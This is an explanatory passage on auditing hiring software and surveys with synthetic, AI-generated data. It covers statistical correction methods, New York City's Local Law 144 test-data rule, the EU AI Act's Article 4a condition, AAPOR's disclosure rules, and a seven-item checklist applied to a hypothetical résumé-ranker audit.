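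An auditor with 1,000 suitable human-written résumés may not need synthetic ones. The comparison is most worthwhile when the synthetic set will be used many times, or when it includes kinds of applicants who are rare in the human set, although a pass gives less assurance about those applicants. A pass also applies only to the versions of the generator and the system that the auditor tested.

The auditor could also correct the synthetic result instead of just accepting or rejecting it. The title of *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) reflects how the method has spread from surveys to tests of AI systems. In a résumé audit, however, the correction saves work only if each human-written résumé has a synthetic counterpart, for example one that the generator wrote from the same employers, dates and skills. The corrected gap is then

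gap in the large synthetic set + average of (gap for a human-written pair − gap for its synthetic counterpart)

As with surveys, the saving depends on how strongly the gaps for the human-written pairs correlate with the gaps for their synthetic counterparts. Without counterparts, the auditor can only correct the synthetic result by adding the difference between the two sets' average gaps. If the average gap is 0.5 points in the synthetic set and 2.0 in the human-written set, the corrected result is 0.5 + (2.0 − 0.5) = 2.0. This is the human-written result, so the synthetic résumés don't affect the estimate, however many there are. They can still help the auditor find places where the system might discriminate, but the auditor would then have to confirm each finding with human-written résumés.

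## Rules on synthetic test data and what an audit should disclose

The law sometimes limits an auditor's choice between real and synthetic data. New York City requires real data in bias audits of hiring software unless there is too little of it. The European Union, by contrast, lets companies use real data on people's ethnicity, religion or health to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work.

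### New York City's rule on test data

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers and agencies must also publish a summary of the results. Enforcement began in July 2023. The details are in the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023).

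The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. In one of the department's examples, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above it. Dividing the women's share by the men's gives a ratio of 0.82. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city sets no minimum.

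The audit must normally use historical data from the tool's use on real candidates. The rule calls all other data "test data", which includes résumés written by language models, like those in Yashwant and colleagues' ManpowerGroup audit. An employer may rely on test data only if the historical data are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit. This covers a company using a tool for the first time or an agency with only six months of insufficient records, but not a company with three years of sufficient records. The published summary must explain why the audit didn't use historical data and how the test data were generated and obtained.

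Beyond that, auditors can choose their own methods. In its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department says it "has not set requirements for test data" so that good practices can develop. It has not defined statistical significance either. A sentence such as "We generated 10,000 résumés with a language model because the tool is new" might well satisfy the duty to explain. The auditor must be independent of the tool's vendor, but the rule does not prohibit using the same model to generate the test data and run the tool.

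The FAQ also bars auditors from inferring real applicants' sex or race. An employer who never asks for this information may therefore have too few usable records, however many people the tool has screened, and so be allowed to use test data instead. This gives an employer who expects a bad result a reason not to ask.

The impact ratio also measures different things depending on the test data. Suppose a tool selects everyone with at least five years of experience, which 60% of the real male applicants and 45% of the real female applicants have. Historical data give women a ratio of 45 / 60 = 0.75, which reflects the total difference between the groups. Matched pairs of synthetic résumés give 1.00, which reflects the direct effect of sex, because both versions show the same experience. An employer could publish either figure as the tool's impact ratio. If a model wrote the men's and women's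 résumés separately, the ratio would not reliably measure either the total difference or the direct effect.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. They list "problematic uses of 'test data'" among the main weaknesses, along with missing demographic data. Some reports omitted basic information, such as the type of data used. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. In August 2026, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still directed employers to the rule and the FAQ.

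### The European Union's condition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 included a provision, Article 10(5), that let developers of high-risk systems process "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. In July 2026 the EU deleted Article 10(5) and moved its content to a new Article 4a, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Several of the conditions matter for synthetic data:

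- The company can't detect and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data".
- It records why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.
- It gives no other party access to the sensitive data.
- It deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The amendment also extended the permission to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. They must meet the same conditions, but the extension doesn't require them to look for bias. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review.

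Article 4a already applies. The EU backdated it to February 2, 2025, so that developers could lawfully start looking for bias before the high-risk requirements take effect. Those requirements will apply to hiring software from December 2, 2027, instead of the original date of August 2, 2026 (law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). They will apply to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2028.

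### Privacy against accuracy

The EU's condition is meant to protect people such as job applicants, who have reason not to want their ethnicity or medical history copied into a test set. But it pushes auditors toward synthetic data for some of the attributes on which generators have performed worst. Van der Linden and colleagues' four models, for example, generated almost no Black workers in a typical occupation. The ban on access by other parties also encourages outside auditors to use synthetic data, at least if regulators apply the ban literally. The duty to delete the data can also prevent a company from repeating a comparison when it updates its software.

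Much depends on the word "effectively", which Article 4a doesn't define. The condition doesn't oblige a company to accept synthetic data that produces wrong results, and the strength of the case for real data depends on what the audit measures. An auditor can measure the direct effect of ethnicity by swapping names, which seldom requires real sensitive data. The total difference, however, depends on how real applicants differ. A company that wants to know whether its software rejects its actual disabled applicants more often than others has a good reason to use real data, and can record that reason. Regulators may read the condition more strictly.

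It can be hard for a company to prove that synthetic data don't work, because the most convincing proof is a comparison with real applicants whose ethnicity or disability is known, which requires the data that the company is trying to justify using. Published tests of the same generator can support the argument without new sensitive data. A comparison with older human-written résumés and randomly assigned names can too, although it doesn't measure the total difference.

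The regulation also doesn't distinguish between very different kinds of "synthetic data". Statisticians can make artificial records from real ones and preserve many of the relationships between traits, while a language model can write a résumé without any data on the applicants. Artificial records based on real applicants are more likely to be adequate for measuring a total difference, but somebody has to process the applicants' sensitive records to make them.

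### Simulated respondents in surveys

For surveys, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading professional body in the field, amended its code of ethics in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents. Researchers should not use words such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. When they release results, they have to disclose:

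- whether AI generated any of the sample, and how;
- how many human responses they collected;
- what else they used AI for;
- at which steps people checked its output.

They also have to provide the number of respondents behind each subgroup figure within 30 days if anyone asks.

These rules require more description than New York's but still leave a large gap, because researchers don't have to compare simulated answers with real ones, overall or by group. Researchers who don't know how anyone validated the AI's output can comply by saying so. AAPOR expects all survey researchers to follow the code, though only its members have pledged to do so. A month earlier, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) had published the findings of an AAPOR task force in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*. The task force also produced a disclosure tool.

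The restriction on the word "poll" may matter more than the disclosures, because people who repeat a headline figure usually keep the word but often leave out the note on methods. 50+1 (2026), a poll aggregator that declines to collect synthetic polls, describes a release labelled "poll" that explained only at the bottom that AI agents had supplied the answers. In August 2026, AAPOR condemned an organization that had admitted inventing polls as a "short-term social experiment". At least one news outlet, some aggregators and a political candidate had already shared them. Inventing a poll is worse than publishing an openly labelled silicon sample, but the case suggests that people may do little to check a number once they take it for a poll.

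The Pew Research Center goes further than disclosure and doesn't report simulated answers as public opinion at all. Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods and innovation, explains why in Pew's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?* Kennedy accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but considers asking real people a core principle of polling.

### Seven things to disclose

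To judge an audit that uses synthetic subjects, a reader needs more information than these rules require. Each item below would expose a failure that could otherwise go unnoticed.

1. The generator's exact version and settings, and whether the system under test uses a related model. A brand name isn't enough, since demographic associations were stronger in GPT-5's profiles than in GPT-4o's. The auditor should also report how many synthetic sets they made and discarded. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or models that give the most favorable result, and a generator makes it easy to keep trying until the software passes.

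2. The full prompts. "We held qualifications constant" may describe only what the auditor asked for. The prompt in Koh and colleagues' study left out the occupation, and ChatGPT gave men and women different ones.

3. Who set each field. For every trait, the auditor should state whether it came from records, from the auditor or from the generator. This would reveal the risk that a gap comes from invented ages or years of experience, like those in Guilbeault and colleagues' résumés.

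4. The checks on the pairs. Readers need to know who compared the two versions side by side, how many pairs they read, and which group each fault favored. Raters who read the scenarios for Claude 2.0 one at a time missed such faults.

5. The number of distinct base texts, as well as the number of profiles. Without the first number, a reader can't tell whether the effective sample size is far smaller than the headline figure.

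6. A comparison with human data for each group, including the number of people. Overall agreement can hide a large error for one group, as it would have for the speakers of African American Vernacular English in the chatbot test. The auditor should publish the differences themselves instead of calling the data "validated", because there is no shared standard for what is "representative enough", as eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) points out.

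7. The claims that the audit does not make. A test of names on matched résumés doesn't show how real applicants fare, and a test of sex and race says nothing about disability. If the auditor doesn't state these limits next to the verdict, readers are likely to take a narrow pass for a general one.

### The list applied to an audit report

Suppose a vendor publishes an audit of a new résumé ranker. According to the summary, the auditor used 10,000 AI-generated résumés, half of them women's, because no historical data existed yet. The ranker selected 40% of the men and 39% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.98 for women. The gap has a margin of error of 2 percentage points, and the auditor concluded that there was "no evidence of sex bias". The vendor then discloses the seven items.

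| Item | Disclosure | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Same model family as the ranker | Small, if men's and women's résumés get the same bonus |
| Prompts | Separate requests for men's and women's résumés | The ratio doesn't isolate the effect of sex |
| Who set each field | The generator chose the years of experience | Experience may have affected the gap |
| Checks | No matched pairs to check, but the women have 0.9 fewer years on average | Nearly equal rates may hide a preference for women |
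| Base texts | 50 for each sex, each reworded 100 times | The margin of error grows to about 14 points |
| Human comparison | The ranker selects 42% of 400 human-written résumés under a woman's name and 35% under a man's | Contradicts the verdict |
| Claims not made | Nothing on real applicants, age or disability | A pass would have covered only part of what readers might assume |

The 14-point margin assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the outcomes of résumés from the same base text, which makes each group of 5,000 equivalent to about 99 independent résumés. For the human-written résumés, suppose that changing the name changed the decision in 52 cases, 40 in favor of the woman's name and 12 in favor of the man's. The 7-point gap then has a margin of about 3.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

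Knowing which model generated the résumés changes little here, although it could matter a great deal if familiar prose raised the ranker's scores more for men's résumés than for women's. The prompts, the experience gap and the base texts are enough to show that the original verdict lacks support, but only the comparison with human-written résumés shows that it is wrong, and in which direction. The auditor could defensibly say that the ranker selected the same human-written résumés 7 points more often under a woman's name, and that nobody has yet tested how it treats the women and men who really apply.
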